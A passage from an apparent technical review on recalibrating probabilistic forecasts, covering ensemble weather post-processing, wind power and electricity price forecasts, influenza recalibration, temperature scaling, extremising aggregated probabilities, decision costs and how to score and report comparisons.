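Changing only the bias or only the spread shows more clearly what each correction does. Walt and colleagues and Asch and colleagues changed only the spread, and the Chinese study of regional forecasts described earlier removed only the bias. The Hungarian study tested a spread-only correction and a combined one, but not a bias-only one. The Washington study tested a bias-only correction, which also narrowed the ensemble, but not a spread-only one.

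The comparison needs all four versions of the ensemble (raw, corrected for bias only, corrected for spread only, and corrected for both) because the improvement attributed to each correction depends on the order in which they are applied. Suppose the bias is half the standard deviation of the errors and the spread ratio is 0.6. The Gaussian formula then gives a CRPS of 0.676 for the raw ensemble and 0.564 after both corrections.

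| Order of correction | After the first step | Share of the gain credited to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, then bias | 0.634 | 38% |
| Bias, then spread | 0.592 | 25% |

Giving a network extra inputs adds a third effect, which comes from the additional information. Measuring this effect separately requires a comparison with a network of the same size that does not receive those inputs.

### Has the gap closed over time?

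In *Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts*, Hemri, Scheuerer and colleagues (2014) applied EMOS to ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of temperature, wind speed and daily rainfall at stations around the world, from January 2002 to March 2014. The gap in skill between the raw and corrected forecasts stayed almost constant, even though weather models improve every few years. A better model gives the correction better forecasts to start from, so the raw and corrected forecasts can improve together.

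Later studies differ in stations, seasons and methods, so they provide only indirect checks. For wind, the gap had clearly not closed by 2025. Kocsis and Baran note that raw ECMWF forecasts had also scored worse than climatology in an earlier study of more than 1,000 stations in Europe and Asia. The Australian results suggest that forecasts made with AI instead of physical equations also need correction, at least for single forecasts checked at stations.

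Model upgrades can also change an ensemble's main fault. In Hungary, the raw coverage of temperature forecasts rose from 46% in the winter of 2010–11 to about 60% in 2012–13, but the newer ensemble had a slight bias that the older one lacked. BMA without bias correction, the best version on the older data, was the worst of the three on the newer data.

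## The same comparison in energy, epidemics, classification and judgement

The arithmetic of centre, spread and discrimination also applies outside weather, so the same pattern should appear wherever forecasters learn a correction from past errors. The evidence from other fields is patchier because many researchers publish a combined score, such as the CRPS, without the point forecast's error.

### Wind power: correcting the input or the output

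Wind power forecasts use a weather model to predict the wind and a second model to convert the weather into megawatts. Phipps, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts*, tested at which stage a correction helps most. They ran each member of ECMWF's ensemble through the power model, which gave an ensemble of power forecasts for up to 24 hours ahead. They then applied EMOS to the weather forecasts, the power forecasts, both or neither, using a 40-day window for the power forecasts. The test data were the simulated output of two German wind farms and the actual output of two Swedish electricity price zones.

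The table shows the change in CRPS relative to no correction, averaged over the forecast ranges. The power model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Data | Weather corrected | Power corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated farm on land | −3.5% | −6.6% | −6.2% |
| Simulated farm at sea | −0.1% | −5.7% | −2.7% |
| Swedish zone 3 | +10.7% | −27.5% | −28.1% |
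| Swedish zone 4 | −0.4% | −5.7% | −6.1% |

Correcting only the weather did little in three cases and made the forecasts worse in the fourth. Phipps and colleagues had trained the power model on reconstructed past weather, so the ensemble never included that model's errors. The rank histograms for 12-hour forecasts at the onshore farm fit this explanation. EMOS made the weather histograms almost flat, but the power ensemble computed from the corrected weather remained about as underdispersed as before. The power histogram became flat only when EMOS corrected the power forecasts directly.

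In zone 3, the errors of the weather forecast and of the power model may have partly cancelled until the correction removed one of them. Much of the large gain from correcting the power there probably came from removing bias. Phipps and colleagues trained the power model on 2015 to 2017 and tested it on 2018 and 2019, and they note that the Swedish figures include growth in installed capacity. A correction fitted on a 40-day window can adjust for that growth. The CRPS alone can't show how much of the gain came from correcting the centre of the forecast and how much from correcting its spread.

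### Electricity prices: a distribution around the same point forecast

In most European markets, an auction sets the next day's electricity prices, and traders have many good models that predict a single price for each hour. *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (2022) includes a test of turning such forecasts into distributions. It uses quantile regression to estimate each percentile of the German price from the point forecasts of an ensemble of neural networks. The MAE rose from 3.610 to 3.668 euros per megawatt-hour, and the RMSE fell from 5.850 to 5.845.

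The CRPS of the new distributions was 1.399. Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024) point out in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* that price forecasters usually leave a factor of two out of the score. By the definition used for weather, the CRPS is therefore about 2.80. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its MAE, here 3.61, so adding a distribution improved the CRPS by 22%, while neither measure of point accuracy changed by more than 2%.

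Conformal prediction, a common method, uses the sizes of past errors to set the width of prediction intervals. In the version that Lipiecki and colleagues use, the intervals are centred on the point forecast, so the median of the resulting distribution equals the point forecast and the MAE can't change. But price errors are often lopsided, and symmetric intervals don't reflect that. In German data from 2020 to 2024, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, found that conformal intervals had good coverage at the 96% and 98% levels, but that the misses fell unevenly above and below the interval.

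In Lipiecki and colleagues' study of electricity price forecasts, the quality of the point forecast mattered far more than the choice of correction. They compared a naive forecast, which repeats the price from the previous day or week, with a regression on past prices, expected demand and expected renewable output. With normally distributed errors around both, the regression's CRPS for Germany in 2022 was 57% lower than the naive forecast's. Replacing the normal errors with conformal prediction, quantile regression or isotonic regression changed the score by about 2% at most. An average of the three corrected distributions scored 4% better than the best of them.

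### Recalibrating against combining in the British market

Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, compare the two kinds of improvement. They forecast all 8,759 hourly prices in the British day-ahead auction during 2025, using only information available before the auction closed. Their models included a neural network and a random forest that forecasts quantiles. They tried to improve the network's forecasts first by conformal recalibration and then by combining them with other models.

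Conformal recalibration moved the ends of the intervals by an amount learned from the previous 60 days. Coverage of the nominal 80% interval rose from 77.8% to 80.1%, and that of the 90% interval from 89.5% to 90.0%. The intervals became 5% to 7% wider. The median forecast did not change, so its MAE stayed at £7.89 per megawatt-hour. The interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty for each miss, got slightly worse, from 51.2 to 51.7 at the 90% level.

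The combination included the network, the forest and a linear model of past prices. It used a regression for each quantile, with weights learned from earlier forecasts.

| Forecast | MAE (£/MWh) | CRPS (£/MWh) | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width (£/MWh) | Interval score (£/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.38 | 5.85 | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 |
| Neural network | 7.89 | 5.59 | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 |
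| Combination | 7.26 | 5.14 | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 |

The combination's MAE and CRPS were both 8% lower than the network's. The equal reductions suggest that its forecasts were better centred. Its interval score was 14% lower, with intervals of almost the same width.

The models also handled price spikes differently. The forest builds its quantiles from prices that followed similar conditions in the past, so earlier spikes remain in its distributions, but it can never forecast a price above the highest in its training data. The network learns a smooth function and does better in the middle of the range. In the 52 hours when the price exceeded £200, the network's 90% interval contained 12% of outcomes, the forest's 71% and the combination's 65%. Conformal recalibration raised the network's coverage only to 19%, because it adjusts every hour's interval by the same amount, however likely a spike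 is. Even a perfect forecast's interval would contain fewer than 90% of outcomes in hours selected by their outcome, but that effect is too small to explain the differences between the models.

### Influenza: learning a correction from other seasons

Influenza forecasters have much less data to learn from than weather forecasters, who can use thousands of days, because there is only one epidemic a year. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2021) recalibrated 27 forecasting models from the FluSight Network, which contributes to the US government's influenza forecasting challenge. The forecasts covered nine seasons in ten US regions and the country as a whole. Some predicted the share of doctors' visits due to influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead, and others predicted the season's start, peak week and peak height.

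Their method uses the PIT values of past forecasts. If $G(p)$ is the share of past PIT values at or below $p$, the recalibrated forecast is

$$F^*(y)=G\big(F(y)\big)$$

For example, if only 80% of past outcomes fell below the stated 90th percentile, the new forecast gives an 80% probability, instead of 90%, that the outcome will fall below that value. Rumack and colleagues averaged three versions of the correction: one with a smoothed $G$, one with a $G$ from a simple two-parameter family, and one that leaves the forecast unchanged. They recalibrated each forecast using only data from other seasons, within three weeks of the same point in the season. The three-week window matters because many models are too cautious, forecasting too little illness while an epidemic grows and too much while it declines. A correction averaged over the whole season would miss both errors.

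The method also shows how much recalibration is worth. Rumack and colleagues prove that, if $g$ is the density of the PIT values, the expected improvement in the logarithmic score is

$$\int_0^1 g(p)\,\log g(p)\,dp$$

This is zero for a flat histogram and grows as the histogram departs from flat. For a Gaussian forecast with half the correct spread it is 0.81, equal to the excess score calculated earlier for that case. The "unfocused" forecaster has a flat histogram despite being wrong every day, so this recalibration would leave its forecasts unchanged.

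For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, recalibration made the PIT values almost uniform for 25 of the 27 models. The other two were worse than a forecast that gave every value the same probability. The logarithmic score improved for almost every model on these forecasts, but for only about three-quarters of them on the seasonal targets. By the end of a season the peak is already known, so the forecasts are nearly certain and right. A correction trained on them wrongly makes earlier forecasts more confident.

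Rumack and colleagues describe the better logarithmic score as better accuracy, but that score also rewards calibration. They did not score a point forecast separately, so the study confirms that calibration improved but doesn't show whether the MAE changed. Their correction could change the MAE, since it shifts the median whenever past outcomes fell above it more often than below.

Combining the 27 models and then recalibrating the result worked better than recalibrating each model first, because averaging does not preserve calibration. *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza* (2022) builds a transformation into the average to address the same problem. Any correction based on past seasons still depends on the next season being similar. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*,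 the coverage of influenza forecasts dropped in mid-November, when hospital admissions rose earlier than expected.

### Classifiers: dividing by one number

A neural network that sorts images into classes computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number $T$ before the conversion:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

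Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the best logarithmic score on examples the network did not train on. If three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4% with $T=1$, and 63%, 23% and 14% with $T=2$. The class with the highest score stays on top for any positive $T$, so changing $T$ does not affect the share of images that the network classifies correctly.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made the method standard in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. To measure calibration, they grouped images by the probability of the top class and averaged the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers in each group. For a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, the method cut the average gap from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. It remains a common baseline for newer methods, but a single $T$ fitted to one kind of image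 may be wrong for another.

Temperature here has the same role as spread in a weather ensemble. Correcting the earlier forecaster, who said 90% when the true frequency was 70%, requires a temperature of about 2.6.

### Neural networks that predict a quantity

Arnold and colleagues applied their isotonic split of the CRPS to seven machine-learning methods for putting a distribution around a neural network's numerical prediction, using eight standard data sets.

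Monte Carlo dropout, a popular method, runs the network many times with a random part switched off each time and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. It discriminated well but was poorly calibrated, much like the raw rainfall ensembles. The Laplace method was better calibrated than dropout but discriminated less well. Conformal prediction and a method that applies isotonic regression to the network's output were well calibrated throughout and often had the best CRPS. Both need only past predictions and outcomes. Even a bell curve of constant width around each prediction did surprisingly well.

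Dropout's lead in discrimination may be partly an artefact, as with the rainfall ensembles, because its distributions vary in width and therefore often cross. The constant-width bell curves never cross, and both of their terms were typically small.

### Probabilities from people and language models

People and language models often state a probability directly, and Platt scaling is a common way to correct it. John Platt proposed the method in 1999 for a different kind of classifier. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

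$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The constant $a$ moves all the probabilities up or down, as a bias correction does. A slope $b$ below 1 pulls them towards 50%, and a slope above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremising. With two classes, temperature scaling is the special case $a=0$ and $b=1/T$.

Averages of several people's probability forecasts often need extremising, which means moving them closer to 0% or 100%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Random errors in forecasts near 0% or 100% have more room to go towards the middle, so they pull the average that way. Each person also makes a less extreme forecast to allow for what they don't know, but the group together knows more than any one member.

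A simple example shows the effect of the second cause. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two judges each receive an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. Each judge forecasts 70% or 30% and is perfectly calibrated. When both say 70%, the true chance is $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or 84%, but the average of their forecasts is still 70%. Doubling the log odds of the average ($b=2$) gives the true chance exactly.

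| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.210 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Average of two judges | 0.193 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| Average with log odds doubled | 0.181 | 0 | 0.069 |

All of the gain in discrimination came from adding the second judge, and extremising removed the miscalibration that averaging had introduced. The right $b$ depends on how much the judges' information overlaps. If both had received the same clue, their average would already be calibrated, and doubling the log odds would worsen the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231, so a forecaster should estimate $b$ from past questions.

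Language models also tend to hedge towards 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects several forecasts from language models, reconciles them, and then recalibrates the result statistically to counter such biases. On questions from active prediction markets, the system did worse than the market's probabilities, but a combination of the two beat the market alone. The system's forecasts evidently contained information that the market price lacked, and recalibrating the price could not have supplied it.

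### What recalibration can reorder

A strictly increasing recalibration keeps cases in the same order of probability, and discrimination depends only on this order. The ROC curve shows discrimination by plotting the share of events a forecaster catches against the share of non-events that trigger false alarms, as the warning threshold moves. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the curve stays the same after any strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts. Platt scaling with a positive $b$ therefore does not change the curve.

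Recalibration can change yes-or-no accuracy even when it keeps the forecasts in the same order. If a forecaster says 40% on days when the event happens 60% of the time, raising the constant $a$ can move those forecasts above 50%, so that they go from mostly wrong to mostly right. This is like removing a bias from a temperature forecast. Temperature scaling has no such constant, so it can't move forecasts across the 50% line.

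With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which cases look most certain. Suppose a network with 100 classes gives one image a top score 2 above a single rival and 20 above the rest, and gives another image a top score 7 above all 99 others. Their top probabilities are 88% and 92%, and at $T=2$ they become 73% and 25%. The second falls much further because the small probabilities of its 99 rivals all grow at once. Each image keeps its label, but a user who sends the least certain images to a human checker would now send the second image before the first.

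Isotonic regression is increasing but not strictly so, so it loses the order of any forecasts it merges. The influenza correction varies from week to week, so it can reorder forecasts usefully. It gives different results for identical forecasts from a growing and a declining epidemic, and Rumack and colleagues point out that this can improve discrimination as well as calibration. The correction adds information about the week of the season, just as correcting a weather forecast by station adds information about the station.

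## Choosing and reporting measures

A correction can greatly change one measure without affecting another, so forecasters should choose a measure before they compare methods. The right choice depends on what the user will do with the forecast.

| What the user does | Suitable measure | Effect of correcting only the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on one number, with errors equally costly in both directions | MAE if the cost grows in proportion to the error, RMSE if it grows with the square | None if the distribution is symmetric |
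| Acts when the probability of an event passes a threshold | Average expense, or calibration near that threshold | Can be large |
| Recalibrates the forecast before using it | Discrimination, or the potential CRPS | Little or none |
| Prepares for rare, extreme outcomes | Brier score for exceeding a fixed threshold, threshold-weighted CRPS, scores for high and low quantiles | Usually large |

A power company that pays the same penalty for each megawatt-hour of surplus or shortfall needs a good median forecast, and a better spread helps it only if the median changes too. A weather service that buys raw model output and runs EMOS on it will remove most of the miscalibration itself, so it should compare models by their discrimination.

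### A frost decision

Suppose protecting a crop costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$ if there is a frost. If the probability of frost is $p$, a farmer who doesn't protect the crop loses $pL$ on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when $p$ is greater than $C/L$, the cost-loss ratio.

Suppose the forecast is 3°C and a farmer who could lose €10,000 to frost can buy protection for €500, so $C/L$ is 5%. If the true spread is 2°C, freezing point is 1.5 standard deviations below the forecast and the chance of frost is 6.7%. Doing nothing costs €668 on average, so protection is cheaper. An underdispersed forecast with a spread of 1°C puts freezing point three standard deviations below the forecast and the chance of frost at 0.1%. The farmer then expects to lose only about €13 by doing nothing, and so does not buy protection. The point forecast is 3°C in both cases, so its error is the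 same and the mistake does not affect the RMSE or MAE.

Suppose that over many nights the forecasts vary around 5°C with a standard deviation of 3°C, while the true spread stays at 2°C.

| Strategy | Nights protected | Average expense per night |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast with the right spread | 28% | €194 |
| Follow the forecast with half the right spread | 13% | €284 |
| Always protect | 100% | €500 |
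| Never protect | 0% | €828 |
| Perfect foresight | 8% | €41 |

Both forecasts have an RMSE of 2°C, but following the narrow one costs nearly 50% more. A farmer with a cost-loss ratio of 50% would lose nothing by using the narrow forecast, because they protect their crop when frost is more likely than not. That happens whenever the point forecast is below 0°C, whatever the spread. The spread matters to users whose cost-loss ratio is far from 50%.

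An evaluator can compute such expenses from an archive of forecasts and outcomes. The formula from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, adds $C$ for each hit or false alarm and $L$ for each miss, then divides the total by the number of forecasts. A forecast adds the most value over climatology for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the event's usual frequency, because climatology gives them no reason to prefer always protecting to never protecting.

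If the evaluator doesn't know the users' costs, one option is to score the forecast at every possible cost-loss ratio $\theta$. Compared with perfect foresight, a miss costs the farmer in the earlier example €9,500 and a false alarm €500. Dimitriadis and colleagues use an "elementary score" that penalises misses and false alarms in the same proportion as these losses, $1-\theta$ to $\theta$. The graph of the average score against $\theta$ is a Murphy curve. Its height at one half is the share of wrong yes-or-no forecasts, and the area under it is the Brier score. If one forecast's curve lies below another's everywhere, it is better for every user with costs of this kind. In the solar-flare comparison described earlier, the American forecast's curve lay below the Korean one's everywhere.

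### Real thresholds and costs

A user can also compensate for a miscalibrated forecast by changing the threshold. In the frost example, the narrow forecast gives a 0.05% chance on nights when the true chance is 5%, so the farmer could protect whenever the forecast exceeds 0.05%. But counting the members of a 50-member ensemble can't produce a probability that small, and the right threshold would change with the forecast range.

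The French weather service, Météo-France, adjusted thresholds in this way for a prototype frost tool for vineyards in the Médoc, near Bordeaux. In *Bridging the gap between ensemble forecasting and end-user needs for decision-making*, Ponzano, Joly and colleagues (2025) assumed that annual production was worth €50,000 a hectare and that a night at 1°C, 0°C or −2°C destroys 5%, 10% or 30% of it. Using an archive of ensemble forecasts already corrected for local effects, they found the probability threshold that would have saved the most money at each temperature. The best threshold was lower for more damaging frosts.

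Over five springs at 20 stations, never protecting was the most expensive strategy. Following the ensemble with the chosen thresholds cost less than following a single forecast, but more than acting with perfect foresight. The thresholds seem to come from the same five springs as the comparison, which would favour the ensemble. Météo-France surveyed commercial users of its probability products and found that their main difficulty was knowing which probability should trigger action, a problem that better-calibrated probabilities wouldn't solve.

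Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* introduces forecast value with the cost-loss model and acknowledges the model's obvious limitations. Real decisions often have more than two options, and the damage can depend on how cold it gets. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, therefore wrote fuller cost functions for frost protection, heat protection and the sale of offshore wind power. They used these to compare ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model, on forecasts for 2021.

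For temperature 15 days ahead, the two forecasts had similar CRPS. The AI model predicted costs better for plants that die only in hard frosts, but its advantage shrank or reversed for plants that die at milder temperatures. The costs actually incurred followed a similar pattern. For wind power one day ahead, the AI model had a slightly worse CRPS but slightly lower costs. Raeth and Ludwig's explanation is that calibration matters only where the costs of two actions cross. If protecting the plants is pointless at both 10 and 15 degrees, misjudging their relative odds doesn't change the decision.

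Raeth and Ludwig's main measure, the cost gap, is the difference between the cost a forecast implies and the cost incurred. They take its absolute value on each case before averaging, so even a perfect forecast can have a nonzero average gap. If the chance of frost is exactly 30% and the user rightly does nothing, the expected loss is $0.3L$ and the actual loss is either 0 or $L$, so the average gap is $0.42L$. The cost incurred is a safer measure. Raeth and Ludwig also scored each model against a different analysis, which may explain some of the differences in scores.

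### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters after a disaster. Following the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it, without asking how often those economists had predicted crises that never came. Such a test rewards anyone who always predicts an extreme. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named after this problem. In its simulation, a third of the variance of the outcome is predictable. The "perfect" forecaster issues the predictable part as the point forecast, and the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it.

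| Point forecast | MAE, all cases | MAE, outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. Much of an extreme outcome's size usually comes from the unpredictable part, so even the perfect forecast tends to be too low. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. Grouping the cases by forecast instead of outcome reveals the extremist's bias. Outcomes average 1 both when the perfect forecaster predicts 1 and when the extremist predicts 3.5.

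The same problem affects full distributions. Leutbecher notes in a course that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the score improper. If the score counts only outcomes above a threshold, forecasters get their best expected score by putting all their probability above it, however unlikely such outcomes are.

Current comparisons of weather models make this mistake, as the study of record heat described earlier shows. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, calculated the RMSE of the ensemble mean on record-breaking observations alone. By that measure, EMOS brought the physics-based ensemble level with the AI models, but the measure doesn't penalize forecasting too many records. The raw ensemble had forecast too few records, which occurred 1.48 times as often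 as it predicted. EMOS forecast too many, and they occurred only 0.72 times as often as it predicted. On the Brier score over all cases, EMOS improved on the raw ensemble by only 14%, compared with the 24% reported earlier for the best AI model.

The remedy is to fix the threshold in advance and score every case, with either the Brier score or the weighted CRPS described earlier, known as the threshold-weighted CRPS. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for point forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) supplies one. For the median, it agrees with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which for a forecast $x$, outcome $y$ and threshold $t$ becomes

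$$\big|\max(x,t)-\max(y,t)\big|$$

With $t=1.64$, the extremist's average score is about 0.86 and the perfect forecaster's is about 0.02. Always forecasting zero also scores about 0.02, because the perfect forecaster's median almost never reaches the threshold. A median contains very little information about rare events, so users concerned with extremes need probabilities or high quantiles.

### Tuning a biased ensemble to the CRPS

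Weather centres also use scores to design their ensembles, and tuning a biased ensemble to the CRPS makes it too wide, as noted earlier. The amount follows from Leutbecher and Haiden's Gaussian formula. With the spread $s$ and the bias $b$ again in units of the error's standard deviation, setting the formula's derivative to zero gives the spread with the best CRPS:

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{2+2s^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{b^2}{2+2s^2}\right)=1$$

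Without bias the solution is $s=1$, and it rises with the bias.

| Bias $b$ | Spread ratio with the best CRPS | Coverage of the 90% interval after a user removes the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 94% |
| 1.0 | 1.47 | 98% |

The extra width helps people who use the raw forecast and harms those who correct the bias first. Leutbecher and Haiden warn in their newsletter article that developers who look only at the CRPS of raw forecasts will move towards ensembles with too much spread. They recommend also scoring bias-corrected forecasts when deciding how the ensemble should represent uncertainty. ECMWF already corrected the bias of its forecasts for the weeks beyond the medium range, so the change would also make development more consistent across ranges. Leutbecher and Haiden would keep the raw CRPS too, since developers need to find and understand biases.

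### How correction can change a ranking

ECMWF considered how to divide a fixed amount of computing between fine and coarse forecast runs. One run with grid points 18 km apart takes as much computing as four at 29 km, so the same resources allow 50 fine runs, 200 coarse ones, or a mixture. Baran, Leutbecher and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical post-processing of dual-resolution ensemble forecasts*, compared these options before and after EMOS, using temperature forecasts for about 4,500 stations in July and August 2016.

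One of several corrections to the forecasts used 30 days of data and pooled stations with similar climates and errors. Another used only ten days and fitted each station separately. The table gives the CRPS, in degrees, for forecasts five days ahead.

| Coarse runs + fine runs | Raw | EMOS, pooled stations, 30 days | EMOS, single stations, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 50 | 1.391 | 1.102 | 1.205 |
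| 40 + 40 | 1.377 | 1.100 | 1.226 |
| 120 + 20 | 1.403 | 1.103 | 1.225 |
| 160 + 10 | 1.412 | 1.106 | 1.228 |
| 200 + 0 | 1.422 | 1.112 | 1.211 |

With pooled stations, EMOS improved every option by about a fifth and cut the difference between the best and the worst from 0.045 to 0.012 degrees. One day ahead, the difference fell from 0.078 to 0.024. Some of the better raw ensembles' advantage evidently came from having smaller errors of a kind that EMOS could remove from all of them. Baran and colleagues conclude that choosing the best mixture matters less to users of corrected forecasts. Kocsis and Baran likewise found that correction narrowed the gap between physics-based and AI ensembles.

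Post-processing can also change how ensembles rank. The balanced mixture of resolutions was the best raw ensemble at every forecast range. But when EMOS was fitted to single stations over ten days, both single-resolution ensembles beat all three mixtures. This is probably because EMOS needs a separate weight for each resolution, so a mixture requires five coefficients instead of four, and ten cases are too few to estimate them. With the better-fitted correction, the balanced mixture led for forecasts up to about a week ahead, and the ensembles with more runs caught up at longer ranges.

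The apparent size of the improvement depends on the measure too. The study includes the quantile score, which for the 98th percentile charges 0.98 per degree when the outcome is above the forecast percentile and 0.02 per degree when it is below. For the median it is half the absolute error. These are the scores of the 50 fine runs one day ahead, with pooled stations:

| Measure | Raw | EMOS | Change |
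|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 2.068 | 1.648 | −20% |
| Quantile score, median | 0.754 | 0.606 | −20% |
| CRPS | 1.258 | 0.869 | −31% |
| Quantile score, 2nd percentile | 0.391 | 0.093 | −76% |
| Quantile score, 98th percentile | 0.340 | 0.081 | −76% |

A farmer worried about frost and an electricity trader who needs the best single-number forecast would value the same correction very differently.

### An experiment that attributes the gain

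To find out where an improvement came from, an evaluator can score five forecasts on the same test cases:

- **Raw:** the ensemble as issued.
- **Centre only:** every member shifted by the same amount, so that the mean is corrected and the distances between members stay the same.
- **Spread only:** each member's distance from the raw mean multiplied by a factor.
- **Both:** the two corrections together.
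- **Climatology:** past outcomes at the same station and time of year.

The evaluator should fit the full correction once, on earlier data, and then apply each part alone. Choosing the spread factor separately, by minimising the CRPS of the biased forecasts, would widen the ensemble to cover the bias. The centre-only version should not use a separate regression for each member, because that also narrows the ensemble, as it did in Washington.

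All five forecasts should take the same form, because the CRPS depends on ensemble size. A perfect ensemble of $K$ members has an expected CRPS $1+1/K$ times that of the full distribution it samples. Replacing five perfect members with that distribution would therefore lower the expected CRPS by 17%, even though there was no bias or spread error to correct. To compare their two correction methods in the same form, Kocsis and Baran took 50 evenly spaced quantiles from each EMOS distribution. Alternatively, Leutbecher's course describes a "fair" CRPS, which estimates the score of an infinitely large ensemble by dividing the second term of the ensemble formula by $2K(K-1)$ instead of $2K^2$.

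The next table applies the experiment to the earlier Gaussian example, with a bias of half the error's standard deviation, a spread ratio of 0.6, and outcomes whose standard deviation is twice the error's. Under these assumptions, Leutbecher and Haiden's formulas give the miscalibration part of the CRPS as the CRPS minus $\varepsilon/\sqrt\pi$, where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the error. Here $\varepsilon$ is 1, except for climatology, where it is 2.

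| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | Coverage of 90% interval | Width | CRPS | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.12 | 0.90 | 62% | 1.97 | 0.676 | 0.112 |
| Centre only | 1.00 | 0.80 | 68% | 1.97 | 0.592 | 0.028 |
| Spread only | 1.12 | 0.90 | 86% | 3.29 | 0.634 | 0.070 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.80 | 90% | 3.29 | 0.564 | 0 |
| Climatology | 2.00 | 1.60 | 90% | 6.58 | 1.128 | 0 |

Correcting the forecast's centre accounts for all of the gain in RMSE and MAE, and correcting its spread accounts for most of the gain in coverage. Correcting only the spread gives better coverage than correcting only the centre, but a worse CRPS.

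The evaluator can avoid the dependence on order described earlier by averaging the results from the two orders. Here that attributes 31% of the gain in CRPS to the spread and 69% to the centre. Leutbecher and Haiden's three-part split of a CRPS change serves a similar purpose and needs no new forecasts, but it uses one fixed order and assumes Gaussian errors.

Comparing a forecast with climatology shows whether it has any skill beyond its calibration. The climatology has to be specific to the place and season. Leutbecher warns that pooling climatology over different places or times of year creates fictitious skill, because a forecast is then credited with skill for predicting that July will be warmer than January.

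### A minimum report

A comparison of raw and corrected forecasts should include at least:

- the MAE of the median and the RMSE of the mean;
- coverage at several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, each with the average interval width;
- a rank or PIT histogram, overall and for important groups such as seasons;
- the CRPS, split into miscalibration and discrimination, with the name of the method used for the split;
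- the same scores for climatology;
- confidence intervals or tests for the differences, which allow for dependence between cases.

A flat histogram doesn't prove that an ensemble is reliable, as Dirkson and Buehner's examples showed, so the histogram should be reported with the other items on the list. Kocsis and Baran's wind study covers most of them. It reports the CRPS, the MAE of the median, scores for six quantiles, histograms, interval coverage and width, a climatology for comparison, and confidence intervals. It doesn't report an RMSE, a decomposition of the CRPS, or coverage at more than one level.

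The usual test of a difference between two forecasts is the Diebold–Mariano test. Let $d_t$ be the difference between their scores on day $t$, averaged over all stations, and let $\bar d$ be its average over $T$ days. The test statistic is

$$\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{V/T}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad V=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma_k$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the daily differences and $\gamma_k$ their covariance $k$ days apart, which in practice the evaluator estimates only for short gaps. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance. Suppose a correction improves the CRPS by 0.03 degrees a day on average over 62 days, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the days were independent, the statistic would be 2.4. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further day, it is only 1.4.

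The block bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by resampling. Kocsis and Baran average the scores over stations for each day, draw random blocks of consecutive days until they have a series of the original length, and recalculate the improvement. They repeat the resampling 2,000 times to see how much the improvement varies. Using blocks preserves the dependence between neighbouring days. A study that runs many tests should also correct for their number, because about one in twenty will look significant at the 5% level by chance. Wessel and colleagues made this correction for 420 combinations of model, score, threshold and forecast range.

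The report should also name the data used as the truth, particularly for extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted cases of record-breaking heat in 2022 in two commonly used gridded data sets, ECMWF's operational analysis and ERA5. They found 795,818 cases in the operational analysis and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on records when judged against the operational analysis, but not consistently when judged against ERA5. They also did better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

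### One score or several diagnostics

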